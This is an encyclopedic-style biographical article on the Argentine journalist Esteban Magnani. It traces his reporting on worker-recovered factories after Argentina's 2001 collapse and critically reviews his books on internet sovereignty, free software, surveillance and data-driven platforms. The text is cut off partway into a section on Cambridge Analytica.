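# Esteban Magnani: Argentine technology journalist, author and university lecturer

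## Training, science writing and the worker-recovered factories

Esteban Magnani, born in Buenos Aires in 1973, is an Argentine journalist, author and university lecturer who writes about digital platforms and artificial intelligence. Magnani previously wrote about the history of science and the factories that Argentine workers reopened without their owners around the economic collapse of 2001. The career is of interest mainly because Magnani approached the technology industry with questions about ownership and control that had already come up in the factories.

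Magnani has a degree in communication sciences from the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA) and a master's in Media and Communication from London, and also lectures at UBA. The author note to *The Silent Change*, the English edition of Magnani's book on the factories, and Herder's author page, *Esteban Magnani*, both give the London institution only as "London University". That could mean any of several colleges, because the University of London is a federation. Neither source gives years for the degrees.

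Magnani's science books overlapped with his reporting on the factories. *Diez teorías que conmovieron al mundo* (Ten theories that shook the world), by Moledo and Magnani (2006), came out three years after his book on the factories. One of its two volumes runs from Copernicus to Darwin, and the other from Democritus to the Big Bang. It presents the theories through the people who proposed them, some of whom risked their careers. Magnani also wrote popular histories of earthquakes and of communication, which the note in *The Silent Change* lists without dates.

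Leonardo Moledo, the senior author of the *Diez teorías*, was a mathematician who wrote more than ten popular science books and directed Futuro, the science supplement of the Buenos Aires daily Página/12, according to the university's science faculty magazine, Exactas UBA (2023). Página/12's obituary, *Adiós al primer científico periodista*, mentions a 1997 Konex prize for the leading figure of the decade in science journalism. Moledo died in August 2014. Magnani's *Tensión en la red* (2014), a book about freedom and control on the internet, appeared the following month with a dedication to Moledo, "quien me enseñó a escribir" (who taught me to write). The *Diez teorías* is their only certain collaboration, though Magnani has also written for Página/12 and the lessons may have taken place at Futuro.

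### The collapse of 2001 and the recovery of a factory

A worker-recovered factory (*empresa recuperada*) is a failed or abandoned business that its former employees restart and run, usually as a cooperative. Argentina had a few in the 1990s. A currency policy led to the wave that Magnani reported on.

President Carlos Menem, in office from 1989 to 1999, fixed the peso at one US dollar to end inflation that had passed 1,000 percent a year. The peg gave the middle class a strong currency but slowly drove local factories out of business. Their costs and debts were now in dollars, and goods from Brazil and China undercut theirs as Menem lowered import duties. Recession began in 1998. Marcelo Ballvé, reporting for Orion (2006), gave an estimate that two thousand factories would eventually go bankrupt. By late 2001 the banks had frozen depositors' savings, and protests on 19 and 20 December, in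 which some thirty-five people died, brought down the government of Fernando de la Rúa. The state defaulted on part of its debt, and in 2002 the peso fell steeply. The sociologist Maristella Svampa, in *Fábricas recuperadas o Sobre la (im)posibilidad de una isla*, puts unemployment at 21 percent, while Peter Ranis, in *Factories without Bosses* (2006), puts it at 25 percent, with 60 percent of the population below the poverty line.

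The clearest example of how workers responded is GIP Metal, a steel-tube maker in Avellaneda, an industrial suburb of Buenos Aires. Magnani tells the story in *El cambio silencioso* (2003), and Ballvé retells it from the book. GIP's owners wanted to hand the firm's assets to a bankruptcy judge, who would divide them among the creditors. Fifty-four of the metalworkers suspected the owners of rigging the bankruptcy to profit from breaking up the plant.

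Workers elsewhere had the same suspicion, often with reason. In *Fábricas resucitadas*, the anthropologist Laura Collin Harguindeguy describes indebted owners who tried to secretly move out machines and raw materials and start again under another company name. The people who worked the machines could not miss this, even if the tax office and the banks did. She also cites a survey of recovered firms in which overdue wages helped to set off the conflict in 77 percent of cases, bankruptcy in 41 percent and an attempt to empty the plant in 35 percent.

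In August 2000 the GIP workers moved into the plant and stayed. Workers elsewhere began by guarding the building from outside, day and night, to stop anyone removing the equipment. When there were too few workers to cover every guard shift, neighbours and friends joined them. At the Chilavert company, a man next door let the workers knock a hole through the shared wall to get in.

Occupying a factory kept its machines in place, but the workers needed a legal entity to gain the right to use them. More than 90 percent of the recovered firms became cooperatives, partly because municipal and provincial governments recommended that form for negotiating an expropriation. At GIP, a judge found evidence of fraud and blocked the eviction order. A federation of cooperatives then persuaded the city of Avellaneda to expropriate the plant and cede it to the workers until they could buy it. The workers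 were running the plant by 2001, and later recoveries followed the same procedure with small changes.

A legal reform in May 2002 gave the workers some help by allowing those at a bankrupt firm to resume production if a majority agreed. Ranis stresses that this lasted only until the court auctioned the factory, and that it gave the workers no priority as buyers. Their lawyers therefore turned to constitutional provisions that permit expropriation, with compensation, for reasons of "public utility". At first they usually won a decree of temporary occupation, which for about two years let a cooperative work in a building it did not own. In *Virtue out of Necessity*, Bigi (2026) contrasts the Argentine pattern of conversion through labour conflict with Italy's negotiated buyouts.

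GIP restarted quickly, but the Cristalux glassworks, also in Avellaneda, took years. The owners dismissed the last 380 employees in December 2000, and in June 2002 a group of the workers pitched a tent at the gate. When a judge let them in that July, they found smashed circuit boards, stripped cables and rats, and half of those who entered on the first day never returned. The rest spent eight months clearing debris, sold ashtrays from a makeshift furnace to buy food, and lit their first industrial furnace in June 2005. A year later the cooperative had 180 members, produced perhaps a tenth of the old output, and paid everyone the same amount, less than 70 dollars a week.

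### What *El cambio silencioso* argues

Prometeo published the book in Buenos Aires in 2003, while several of these fights were still going on. Ranis, who visited about a dozen of the factories, called it an "excellent depiction of five case studies". Editorial Teseo, announcing the English edition, billed the book as the first on the subject, but Ranis lists others from the same year in his notes, including Gabriel Fajn's *Fábricas y empresas recuperadas*, and it is hard to establish which appeared first.

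Magnani writes as much about how the takeovers changed people's sense of what was possible as about their effect on employment. Lalo Paret, a community activist who took part in several of them, told him that after so many years without options the mere existence of a path "in itself is a revolution, a great silent change". The book's title echoes those words. According to the summary of the English edition, the workers went ahead despite the scepticism of politicians and part of society, and their success encouraged others to try. A worker at Brukman, a suit factory in the centre of Buenos Aires, says in the book that the workers knew what a suit and its cloth cost, and that people who can run a factory "can also run a country", which the worker says is what owners were afraid of.

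The practical part of this has held up. Brukman is a fair test because police evicted its workers in April 2003, the year the book came out. They camped near the entrance, petitioned the city, went back to work by December under a temporary expropriation and obtained a permanent one in November 2004. Running a country is a different question, and the size of the movement matters to it. For that size, Magnani relied on Eduardo Murúa, president of the Movimiento Nacional de Empresas Recuperadas (MNER), one of the two associations that organised the takeovers. Murúa had a reason to favour a high number, and academic researchers counted far fewer firms at about the same time. Ranis attributes such gaps to definitions, since only some counts include plants where the workers were still fighting for possession.

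Surveys by the Programa Facultad Abierta, a UBA research programme, and the register of the state institute for cooperatives cover later years. Juan Pablo Hudson uses the surveys in *Veinte años de recuperaciones de empresas por los trabajadores en la Argentina* (2022), and Kasparian and Rebón (2022) cite the register.

| Date | Enterprises | Workers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | 98 | about 8,000 | Di Marco, Palomino and colleagues, cited by Ranis |
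| Early 2003 | 162 | 13,000 | Murúa, cited by Magnani |
| Mid-2003 | 140 | 10,000 | Buenos Aires city government, cited by Ranis |
| July 2004 | 200 | about 15,000 | José Abelli, vice president of MNER, interviewed by Ranis |
| 2008 | 160 | more than 10,000 | Collin Harguindeguy |
| 2018 | 384 over twenty years | more than 15,500 | Programa Facultad Abierta, cited by Hudson |
| 2022 | 431 | not given | State register, cited by Kasparian and Rebón |

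Even Abelli's figure is a tenth of the two thousand factories that failed. Worker takeovers did spread, but they reached only a small part of the Argentine working class.

### Cooperative or state property

Everyone in the movement agreed that the workers should run the plants, but they disagreed about who should own them. The workers of Zanón, a large ceramic tile factory in the Patagonian province of Neuquén, wanted the state to take the factory without paying for it and leave them in control. They had started production early in 2002, after a lockout, without permission from the bankruptcy judge or the provincial legislature, which hardly any other group dared to do. According to Ranis, by August 2005 Zanón employed 480 people, up from 380 when it closed, and made 300,000 square metres of tile a month, up from 20,000. The workers all earned the same, made decisions in weekly assemblies,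 and had built a neighbourhood health clinic. They saw the factory as serving the community and not the market, and wanted state ownership to secure that.

The bankruptcy code already provided for cooperatives, and a judge or a city council could approve one without taking on a factory. Supporters of cooperatives disagreed over how much to ask of the state. Murúa wanted a national expropriation law covering some ten thousand bankrupt firms, and a small subsidy for each worker. Luis Caro, who led the rival association, the Movimiento Nacional de Fábricas Recuperadas por los Trabajadores, told Ranis not to waste time looking for credits and subsidies in Argentina. Caro counted on the workers' sacrifices in the first months and on the money saved by doing without managers, who had often earned ten to twenty times the average wage.

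Politics largely settled the question of ownership. Under President Néstor Kirchner, who took office in 2003, expropriation without payment was unlikely, and in August 2005 a court ruling opened the way for Zanón's workers to form a cooperative, FaSinPat, short for "factory without bosses". They still aimed for state ownership. A member of a toolmaking cooperative later told Hudson that the cooperative was better than what Marxism proposes because nobody gives orders, not even the state. But the worker conceded that the cooperative had to follow the rules of the market, which strengthens the Zanón workers' case for state ownership.

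Hudson's research, which began in 2004, is largely about those rules. The president of the same toolmaking cooperative described losing an order for an industrial blade, for which it had quoted 1,200 pesos, to a firm that charged 1,800 but could deliver the next day. The cooperative needed thirty days to wait for a sample, draw up a design and order the material, because there were too many types of blade, changing too often, to keep them all in stock. Cooperatives under that kind of pressure speed up and call fewer assemblies. In Hudson's account, 1999 to 2003 was the most egalitarian period. By the 2011–2015 period, assemblies had declined sharply, office staff had become a separate group, and equal pay had ended. Hudson did the fieldwork only in Rosario and spent much of it in the more profitable cooperatives, where the effect should be strongest, so the pattern may be milder elsewhere.

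The cooperatives preserved jobs better than they preserved equality. Hudson cites a 2016 survey that found a closure rate of 3 percent, which is remarkably low for firms that had already gone bankrupt once. But the survey predates most of the recession under President Mauricio Macri, who governed from 2015 to 2019, and a firm can stay open by paying very low wages. State subsidies, which two ministries began paying in 2004, also helped the cooperatives. Still, workers kept taking over failed firms throughout the boom of 2003 to 2011, which suggests that the method had outlasted the emergency that produced it.

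The takeovers also did not turn most of the workers into radicals. Svampa criticizes early writing on the recovered factories for swinging between dismissing them as self-exploitation and celebrating an anti-capitalist vocation, with little evidence for either. In a 2003 survey by the sociologist Julián Rebón, which Svampa reviews, 45.8 percent of the workers blamed unemployment on foreigners taking Argentine jobs. At Zanón, the most politically advanced case, the figure was 43.3 percent. The Brukman worker's remark about running a country therefore reflected one view among several, and *El cambio silencioso* covered the factories in the years when such views were easiest to find.

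### *The Take* and The Working World

Also in 2003, Magnani worked on a Canadian documentary about the recovered factories. Naomi Klein, who wrote *No Logo*, and the journalist Avi Lewis were spending a year in Argentina, most of it with workers in recovered companies, by their own account in The Nation's *Argentina*. Their film, *The Take* (2004), which Lewis directed and Klein wrote, follows thirty unemployed auto-parts workers who walk into their idle factory, unroll sleeping mats and refuse to leave. Author notes on Magnani tend to be vague about his role, and Education International's *Esteban Magnani* mentions a collaboration with the two. The National Film Board of Canada's credits for *The Take* (2004) list him as one of four field producers, under a senior field producer. Field producers generally find people to film and arrange the shooting on location. Magnani was reporting a book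 on the same factories, which would have put him in a good position to do this, though the credits do not show how the four divided the work.

The film led Brendan Martin, an American who was chief technical officer of a Wall Street financial services firm, to move to Buenos Aires in November 2004, the year he saw it, and set up a lender for cooperatives called The Working World, known in Argentina as La Base. Hudson notes that banks never regarded the recovered firms as creditworthy, and a cooperative with a temporary permit could not offer its building as security because it did not own it. The president of La Cabaña, a dairy cooperative, told Hudson that it had no financing for raw materials and needed the money when a buyer offered to take all its butter, although the butter would have been sold under other brands and La Cabaña's own would have disappeared from the supermarkets.

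Within a year Martin was overseeing a fund of 200,000 dollars, from which The Working World, staffed mostly by Argentines, made small loans to worker-run cooperatives. Orion names the shoemaker CUC, the metalworks Crometal and the balloon factory La Nueva Esperanza among the borrowers. The Working World also ran an online shop that sold the cooperatives' goods abroad, including blue glass plates from Cristal Avellaneda. Orion gives no interest rates, repayment terms or default figures, so it is hard to say how well the lending worked.

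Magnani was a member of The Working World by the time Teseo published the updated English edition, *The silent change*, listed as 2009. The author note does not say when Magnani joined or in what post, but it mentions a Swedish translation of the book and articles on the factories for Canada and Italy. Martin's foreword discusses the Argentine factories in the context of the financial crisis then under way. The original text of 2003, which Ranis praised, is older than The Working World. By the time of the English edition, Magnani and Martin both belonged to the organisation, which lent money to firms of the kind the book describes. This is a reason for caution about the edition's confidence in those firms' prospects.

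## The move to technology: television, radio and "Tensión en la red"

In 2011 Magnani interviewed Pablo Vannini, a member of gcoop, an Argentine software cooperative, and Osiris Gómez, who helped run a volunteer wireless network in Buenos Aires. Both interviews went into *Tensión en la red*, for which Magnani reworked articles from Página/12 and the magazine Caras y Caretas, along with material from a television column. The date of Magnani's first technology article is unknown. One from September 2013, an interview with the cryptographer Hugo Scolnik, ran in Moledo's supplement, Futuro, so at least some of the technology writing appeared where a science writer would have published anyway.

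According to Herder, Magnani hosted the technology segment on the news programme of TV Pública, the state broadcaster, from 2012 to 2015. In 2015 he also presented a series called *2020* for TecTV, the state science channel. *Datos y tecnología digital* (Ayala, 2021), a journal interview with Magnani, lists both as former posts. Neither source mentions radio, and no station, programme or date is on record for any regular radio work.

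Magnani's reasons for changing subject are also undocumented. The book's introduction mentions his work on digital technology but doesn't explain what led to it. Cooperatives are the most likely link. Vannini commented on the drafts and was the first person to back the book on the crowdfunding site idea.me. But Magnani also mentions having used Linux, a free operating system, for ten years, so his interest dates back to about 2004, when worker-recovered factories were still his main subject. He had a domestic reason too, as he looked after his mother's computer and moved her to Linux because he was tired of reinstalling Windows every time it got a virus.

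### The email to a neighbour

Autoría published *Tensión en la red: Libertad y control en la era digital* (Tension in the net: freedom and control in the digital age) in September 2014. The book's first part covers the physical internet, which most users never think about, and uses an email as its main example.

Someone in Almagro, a neighbourhood of Buenos Aires, sends a neighbour an email through Gmail. The message goes to the local internet provider and then to Las Toninas, the beach town where the submarine cable comes ashore. From there it follows a ring of optical fibre around Latin America to Miami and reaches Gmail's servers in the United States, where the neighbour's inbox is probably also stored. When the neighbour checks for messages, the email returns by the same route. The round trip takes a couple of seconds and ends a few metres from where it began.

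Magnani draws an economic and a legal consequence. Hosting a website is cheaper in the United States than in Argentina, so there is little demand for local hosting and therefore little investment in it. US law also limits spying on US citizens but gives foreigners no such protection.

Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had shown what this meant in practice. From June 2013, newspapers published documents he had taken from the agency, revealing PRISM, a programme for obtaining data through companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. Magnani points out that specialists already knew much of this. A technician had described a restricted room at the telephone company AT&T where equipment filtered internet traffic for the NSA. Scolnik recalled two FBI agents joking, about ten years earlier, that they spied on only 99 percent of people, since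 the other 1 percent were too good with technology. Snowden's documents provided proof. For instance, when Microsoft advertised strong encryption for its Outlook email service in 2012, an internal NSA memo described this as a problem. According to a later memo, Microsoft and the FBI had a working way round the encryption by 12 December.

Magnani is less careful about how useful the surveillance was. In the book he puts its usefulness at "practically none", relying on Snowden's statement to the European Parliament, which cited a US oversight board. The board's January 2014 finding was about the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In July 2014 the same board judged the separate programme that includes PRISM to be valuable for intelligence, so its findings don't support calling PRISM useless, though one can still object to PRISM on other grounds.

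Magnani's treatment of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment machines, has a similar weakness. He quotes a New York Times report that Siemens had worked with a US laboratory to identify vulnerabilities in its industrial controllers, and concludes that Siemens helped to create a weapon against its own customer. The quoted passage does not show that Siemens knew what the laboratory's findings were for.

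The email example holds up better, though it combines two problems that need different solutions, the route of the message and the location of the inbox. A cable that avoids Miami does not help a Gmail user whose messages are stored on a server in the United States. As Magnani notes, a national email service with servers at home may still send its traffic through US cables. Encryption would protect the text on any route if only the two neighbours held the keys, but it would not hide that they had written to each other. Pablo Etcheverry, an Argentine government technology official, told Magnani that encryption could be a secure layer on top of hardware one does not trust. It takes some time and computing power, but far fewer resources than an ocean cable.

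### Technological sovereignty

Much of the first part is nevertheless about cables, because Magnani wants not only private email but also technological sovereignty, a country's ability to own, understand and govern the digital systems it depends on.

Brazil went furthest in responding to Snowden's documents, which showed that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and on the state oil company, Petrobras. This spying is hard to explain as counterterrorism. Rousseff cancelled a state visit to Washington, and Brazil gave a fighter-jet contract worth 4.5 billion dollars to Sweden's Saab instead of Boeing. The government proposed a law requiring companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil, and announced a free encrypted email service run by the post office. It also backed a 34,000-kilometre cable linking the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), at a cost of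 1.5 billion dollars, and discussed another cable directly to Europe.

Argentina's plans focused more on access. A state company, ARSAT, was building telecommunications satellites and a national fibre network planned to reach 58,000 kilometres. By February 2014 it had laid 15,453 kilometres and obtained or arranged access to about 12,800 more through purchases and exchanges. Magnani compares this with the private operators, which had laid roughly as much in twenty years, but only where it was profitable. The best evidence for the policy is Tierra del Fuego, the island province in the far south, which had received its internet by radio link or through Chile at very high prices. After ARSAT connected a submarine cable in 2013, local providers offered better service for less money, though Magnani gives no prices.

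The South American regional bloc, UNASUR, wanted to connect such national networks. When a Peruvian watched a documentary on an Argentine state website, the data travelled through Miami, where providers from different Latin American countries exchanged traffic. The bloc planned exchange points at the borders and its own fibre ring. Emmanuel Jaffrot, a senior official of the Argentine fibre plan, called the price of internet access "colonialist", since Argentines paid in dollars to see their own photographs on Facebook.

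Global providers can answer Jaffrot by pointing out that storing everything separately in each country is expensive, and that copies in several countries keep a service running when part of the network fails. They also have a commercial reason to shorten the distance data travels. Magnani reports that Google was already keeping some search results in Argentina, and Samsung its phone updates, because this was faster and saved them money. Storing data locally does not solve the legal problem, but it weakens the claim that only the state will bring data closer to its users.

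A harder objection is that a sovereign network gives power to a government, which may use it against its own citizens. Magnani acknowledges this and devotes a chapter to China. At least 500 million Chinese users reached the outside world through three monitored gateways. If someone kept trying to open a banned page, the system cut the connection for several minutes. After ethnic unrest in 2009, the government disconnected all of Xinjiang province for ten months. China was also a partner in the BRICS cable, and Magnani accepts that independence from one power is not the same as freedom.

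Argentina had a smaller version of the problem. In 2011 it adopted SIBIOS, which lets the police compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with those of the whole population, not just suspects. Magnani asks what a dictatorship would have done with it, a serious question in a country whose last dictatorship ended in 1983. The defence is that Argentina and the United States both have some public oversight and that Facebook already has more information than SIBIOS does, but the second point is weak because Facebook cannot arrest anyone.

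The Argentine chapter also relies heavily on Jaffrot, Etcheverry and the director of a state microchip project, who all describe programmes they ran. Magnani himself was working for the state broadcaster at the time. The chapter includes some criticism, for example that the government was expanding free digital television just as people were watching less of it, but no independent engineer or economist assesses whether the money was well spent.

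The results were mixed. ARSAT-1 went into orbit in October 2014 and ARSAT-2 a year later, but ARSAT-3 did not follow in 2017 as planned. The BRICS cable, which its promoters had promised by 2015, was not built, but a cable from Fortaleza to Portugal opened in 2021 as EllaLink. Brazil's congress dropped the local storage requirement before it passed its internet law in 2014. UNASUR began to fall apart in 2018, when half its members, including Argentina and Brazil, suspended their participation. Magnani had warned that a change of government could undo a regional alliance, and that Argentina's own policies rarely survived one either. His warning proved more accurate than the chapter's closing optimism about rebalancing the world's technological map.

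### Free software

The second part, on free software, argues that a country that cannot build all its own hardware can at least know what its programs do. Free software is software whose code anyone may run, read, change and share, whereas the owner of proprietary software keeps the code secret and sells permission to use it.

Magnani tells the story through a printer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Richard Stallman was a programmer. People in his laboratory shared a printer on another floor and had altered its software to notify them when a job was ready. In 1980 the laboratory bought a new Xerox printer, and Stallman found that nobody could make the same change because Xerox had not supplied the code. He went on to start GNU, a project to write a complete free operating system.

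Other programmers had seen companies take shared code and close it. To prevent this, Stallman and a group of lawyers wrote the General Public License. The author keeps the copyright and uses it to let anyone change the program and pass it on, provided the new version carries the same licence. GNU still lacked a working kernel, the core that connects programs to the machine. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, wrote one in 1991 and put it under Stallman's licence the next year. Most people call the combination Linux.

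The Argentine example is a bank, Credicoop. The supplier of one of its internal programs stopped supporting the program and told the bank to buy a new version, but offered no way to transfer the existing data, so staff would probably have had to retype it. Nobody else could legally repair the program. Credicoop hired gcoop to write a replacement as free software, which any other firm could take over later. Cooperatives like gcoop charge for adapting programs and do not sell licences. Magnani's main point is that a customer tied to one supplier has very little bargaining power. The example is persuasive, but Magnani gives no costs and does not say how the new system performed. Vannini's part in the book is a reason to want those details.

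Governments had a simpler motive for using free software, which was to save money. Brazil reported in 2008 that free software had saved it almost 170 million dollars in licences, and the French state put its saving from a free office suite at about 300 million euros. These figures leave out the cost of retraining staff and converting files, which can be large.

Bill Gates argued the other side in 1976, in an open letter to hobbyists who were copying Microsoft's version of the BASIC programming language. He asked who could afford to spend three years writing, debugging and documenting a program and then give it away. Magnani replies that Gates had built on a language that Dartmouth College developed for teaching and never charged for. That reply is fair, but it does not answer Gates's question. Credicoop knew what it needed and could pay for it in advance, but a program for millions of home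 users has no such customer, so somebody must take the risk of writing it before anyone pays for it.

Magnani's claims about security are too strong. The book says that no viruses exist for Linux, which was not true in 2014, although home users seldom met them. Magnani also argues that spying code could not last long in a free program because so many people read the code. Five months before the book came out, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been present for two years in a free encryption library used by a large share of the world's websites. Heartbleed was an accident, not a back door, but it showed that very few people may read code that is open to everyone. Magnani argues more convincingly elsewhere that a free program needs a large and active community to be any good.

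Linux ran on nearly 2 percent of desktop computers and Windows on about 90 percent, by the book's estimate. Magnani attributes this to habit and marketing, and thinks only the state is big enough to change it. Argentina tried to, notably with the laptops it gave to secondary school students.

### The user as product

The third part is about companies that charge nothing. After wiping a slow Android phone, Magnani was about to reinstall a torch app that the children in the family liked to play with, but this time read the permissions first. The app requested full internet access and the right to take photographs and video, neither of which a torch needs. The Angry Birds game requested the phone's identity and approximate location, which helped target advertising. Once a company has collected such data, an intelligence agency will want it too, and leaked documents indicated that the NSA was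 using it.

The chapter title is "El producto sos vos" (You are the product). Newspapers and television have always sold their audiences to advertisers, but the seller now knew more about each person. Magnani finds this harder to judge than spying, since people agree to it and get something in return. Someone whose lights have gone out can type "electrician" into Google and find one nearby, because Google knows where the person is. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track its users, gives a more general answer.

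Android also shows the limits of free software, the remedy in the book's second part. Magnani describes Android as free software but notes that it practically requires people to open a Google account. Google still collects the data even though anyone can read the code. The alternatives in the book did not last. Mozilla gave up on its Firefox phones within about two years, and Canonical dropped the phone version of Ubuntu in 2017.

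Magnani had some hope for Telegram, a messaging app that friends were joining in early 2014, apparently because people who understood technology recommended it. The book reports its makers' claim that it was secure and encrypted, but notes that some experts had doubts. They had reason for doubt, since Telegram does not encrypt ordinary chats from end to end and so can read them. WhatsApp, which belongs to the US giant Facebook, has encrypted all personal messages this way since 2016. It therefore protects the content of messages better than Telegram does, although it still records whom its users write to.

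By 2021 Magnani had less faith in individual choice. Magnani told Ayala that people gave up a lot by staying off Facebook and could lose their jobs for refusing to use Google, Zoom or WhatsApp. Magnani still used Ubuntu and recommended DuckDuckGo to reduce the damage, but saw a greater need for states, preferably acting together, to understand the problem and provide alternatives.

### The plough and the Creative Commons licence

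The last part covers copyright, open access to science, WikiLeaks, the Arab Spring and big data, which it illustrates with the examples of Barack Obama, influenza and film. In the introduction, Magnani sets out the case against strong intellectual property with a thought experiment about the plough.

People began using ploughs about 5,500 years ago. Better harvests left a surplus, which freed some people to do things other than grow food. If the inventor had held a patent, farmers would have handed over part of that surplus for permission to plough, and everyone who improved the design would have added another fee. Magnani doubts that the inventor would have had more good ideas after getting rich. It seems more likely that the ideas came from other people, who had time to think because the surplus fed them.

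An obvious objection is that patents expire. A modern patent lasts about twenty years, so anyone could have used the plough freely for nearly all of its history, and the inventor would have had to publish the design in exchange for the patent. The plough was also cheap to develop. Patents are easiest to justify in the pharmaceutical industry, which Magnani names as one of the worst cases, because a new drug needs years of trials and is then easy to copy.

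The argument is stronger for software, where a twenty-year patent outlasts most products and nearly every program builds on earlier ones. In 1999 Amazon obtained a US patent on one-click buying. Apple paid for a licence the following year, while the European authorities refused the patent as too broad. Someone would very likely have thought of one-click shopping without eighteen years of protection.

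Magnani does not want to abolish intellectual property. He thinks authors should be able to live from their work, and that those who contribute more may earn more. He objects to rewards with no upper limit, but in the introduction he does not say where the limit should be or who would set it.

*Tensión en la red* has a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets authors permit in advance some of the uses that copyright forbids. Anyone may copy or adapt the book if they credit Magnani, make no commercial use of it and release any adaptation on the same terms. Magnani chose the licence because, in his view, digital copies cost almost nothing, so the law is now the main barrier to reading, and a book should be open to those who cannot pay. Crowdfunding made this easier, since nearly fifty backers had contributed money before publication.

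The ban on commercial use is stricter than the rules of free software, which let anyone sell a program or charge for changing it. Under a licence like the book's, gcoop could not have charged Credicoop for adapting other people's code. A cooperative press would have to ask Magnani before printing *Tensión en la red* for sale.

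## University teaching and the critique of data-driven platforms

Two years after *Tensión en la red*, Magnani became director of a degree in audiovisual and digital media at the Universidad Nacional de Rafaela (UNRaf), a young state university in the province of Santa Fe. Herder dates the directorship from 2016 to 2021 and lists Magnani as still teaching there and at UBA, but its note is undated, so it is unclear whether both posts continue in late 2026. At UBA, Magnani belongs to the Faculty of Social Sciences and has lectured on contemporary thought. The author notes do not list a current course or a third university.

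UNRaf's course on culture and communication has its own textbook, *Cultura, sociedad y tecnologías digitales* (2023). Ricardo Diviani coordinated it and wrote two of the five chapters. Mariana Maestri and Sebastián Stra, guests from the Universidad Nacional de Rosario, wrote one each. Magnani's chapter, on how a few companies came to dominate the internet, has the same title and most of the same section headings as a 2020 essay.

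### *La jaula del confort*

Magnani published *La jaula del confort* (The comfort cage), with a subtitle about who makes your decisions, with Autoría in 2019. He describes this comfort in a 2020 essay, *Educación y tecnologías. Adentro de la caja*, available online from the Peruvian research institute GRADE. People, he writes, have got used to finding an address without a street guide, ordering goods from an armchair and gorging on irresistible series. In exchange they hand over data, which companies use to build more tools that are just as pleasant.

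A platform is a company that runs a digital space where others meet, trade or communicate, and collects data on what they do there. Linares, Pulleiro and colleagues, in *Internet, redes sociales y big data*, summarise the book's economic argument as one about dispossession. In Magnani's view, platforms take what people produce together and make it private property, and the users who supply the raw material work without pay.

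The comparison with unpaid work has limits, since users get a service in return. A single search history is also worth very little until a company combines it with millions of others. But this supports Magnani's critique, because paying each user a few dollars would leave the company in control of the valuable combined data.

The book also draws on neuroscience to argue that social networks stimulate the brain before conscious thought begins, and that most everyday behaviour is unconscious. Concentration means shutting other things out, and the brain needs uninterrupted time to store anything complex in long-term memory, so a phone that interrupts all day leaves its owner with shallow attention. This is a plausible account of distraction, but it does not establish the subtitle's hint that a company can decide what a distracted person will buy or how that person will vote.

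### How the platforms came to live on data

In the 2021 interview with Ayala, Magnani gives the history behind this, crediting the first half to *Capitalismo de plataformas* by the Canadian theorist Nick Srnicek. By the 1990s investors had more money than they could profitably place in industry, and governments had loosened their controls on finance. The money went into telecommunications and the internet, where nobody yet knew how to make a profit. Technology shares rose about 300 percent between 1997 and 2000. Then some investors began to doubt they would recover their money and pulled out, others followed, and thousands of companies failed. The survivors had little competition and plenty of idle cables and servers.

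Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ranked each web page by how many other pages linked to it, much as academics count citations. This let them use millions of small human decisions to build a better search engine. They had said they would never rely on advertising for income, and in 1999 they considered selling the company for 750,000 dollars. In 2000 they gave in and began selling ads. According to Magnani, the company took in 86 million dollars the next year, and its parent, Alphabet, took in almost 162 billion in 2019, more than 80 percent of it from advertising.

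Data made Google's advertising valuable. Traditional surveys recorded what a sample of people said they liked, and the results were often out of date by the time an advertiser saw them. Google could record what people did, and after it bought the Android phone system, it could do so all day.

Magnani relies for the second half of the account on Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term surveillance capitalism for business built on collecting data about people to predict and sell their future behaviour. A company uses part of the data to improve its service and feeds the rest to software that predicts what each person will do. Competition then pushes the company to intervene, because it can best predict an action that it helps to bring about. Magnani's examples of such interventions are a friend's post, an infuriating article and an offer that expires in a few minutes.

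Zuboff's best-known case is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which players walked around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid for the players who came in. Magnani adds that the algorithm calculated how to deliver them tired and hungry enough to buy something, but he cites no evidence for this. The payments alone show that a company can sell people's movements while they think they are only playing.

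Magnani does not accept all of Zuboff's argument. She returns to the ideas of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that people differ from laboratory rats only in the number of variables that govern them, and that what we call freedom is ignorance of those variables. Zuboff rejects this view but describes companies that succeed by acting on it. Magnani (2020), in *Reseña de The age of surveillance capitalism*, complains that the reader waits in vain for a theory that would explain the power of data without reducing people to predictable machinery.

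Magnani wavers between a strong and a weak claim about the power of data to manipulate people. In his essay on education, he writes that if surveillance capitalism aims to manipulate the masses one individual at a time, the future has already arrived. Two pages later, he says the great power of data is only to find the people whom the right stimulus is most likely to influence.

The weaker claim has good support in an example Magnani takes from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, about the American for-profit college company Corinthian Colleges. A 2013 lawsuit revealed that the company looked for people who were "isolated", "impatient" and low in self-esteem, and who had few people in their lives who cared about them. Recruiters then sold them expensive courses with false claims about what graduates achieved, and the students went into debt. The company could exploit these students by knowing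 who was desperate, without controlling their minds.

Magnani overstates the evidence that Facebook can swing elections. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed 60 million users a reminder to vote, with photographs of friends who had clicked an "I voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the photographs, and a control group saw nothing. Magnani writes that those who saw their friends voted 2 percent more, or 340,000 people, and compares this with the 2.1 percent by which Trump trailed Hillary Clinton in the popular vote in 2016. These figures don't match, since 2 percent of 60 million is 1.2 million. In the published study, the 2 percent was a difference in clicks on the button. The difference in recorded votes was about 0.4 percent, and most of the 340,000 were friends of people who had seen the message. The experiment also encouraged voting in general,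 not voting for one side. Facebook could still have tipped a very close election by reminding only one side's supporters, but the effect would have been much smaller than Magnani suggests.

### Cambridge Analytica

Magnani's main political example is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then for Trump in the 2016 presidential race. It had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, nearly all without their knowledge.

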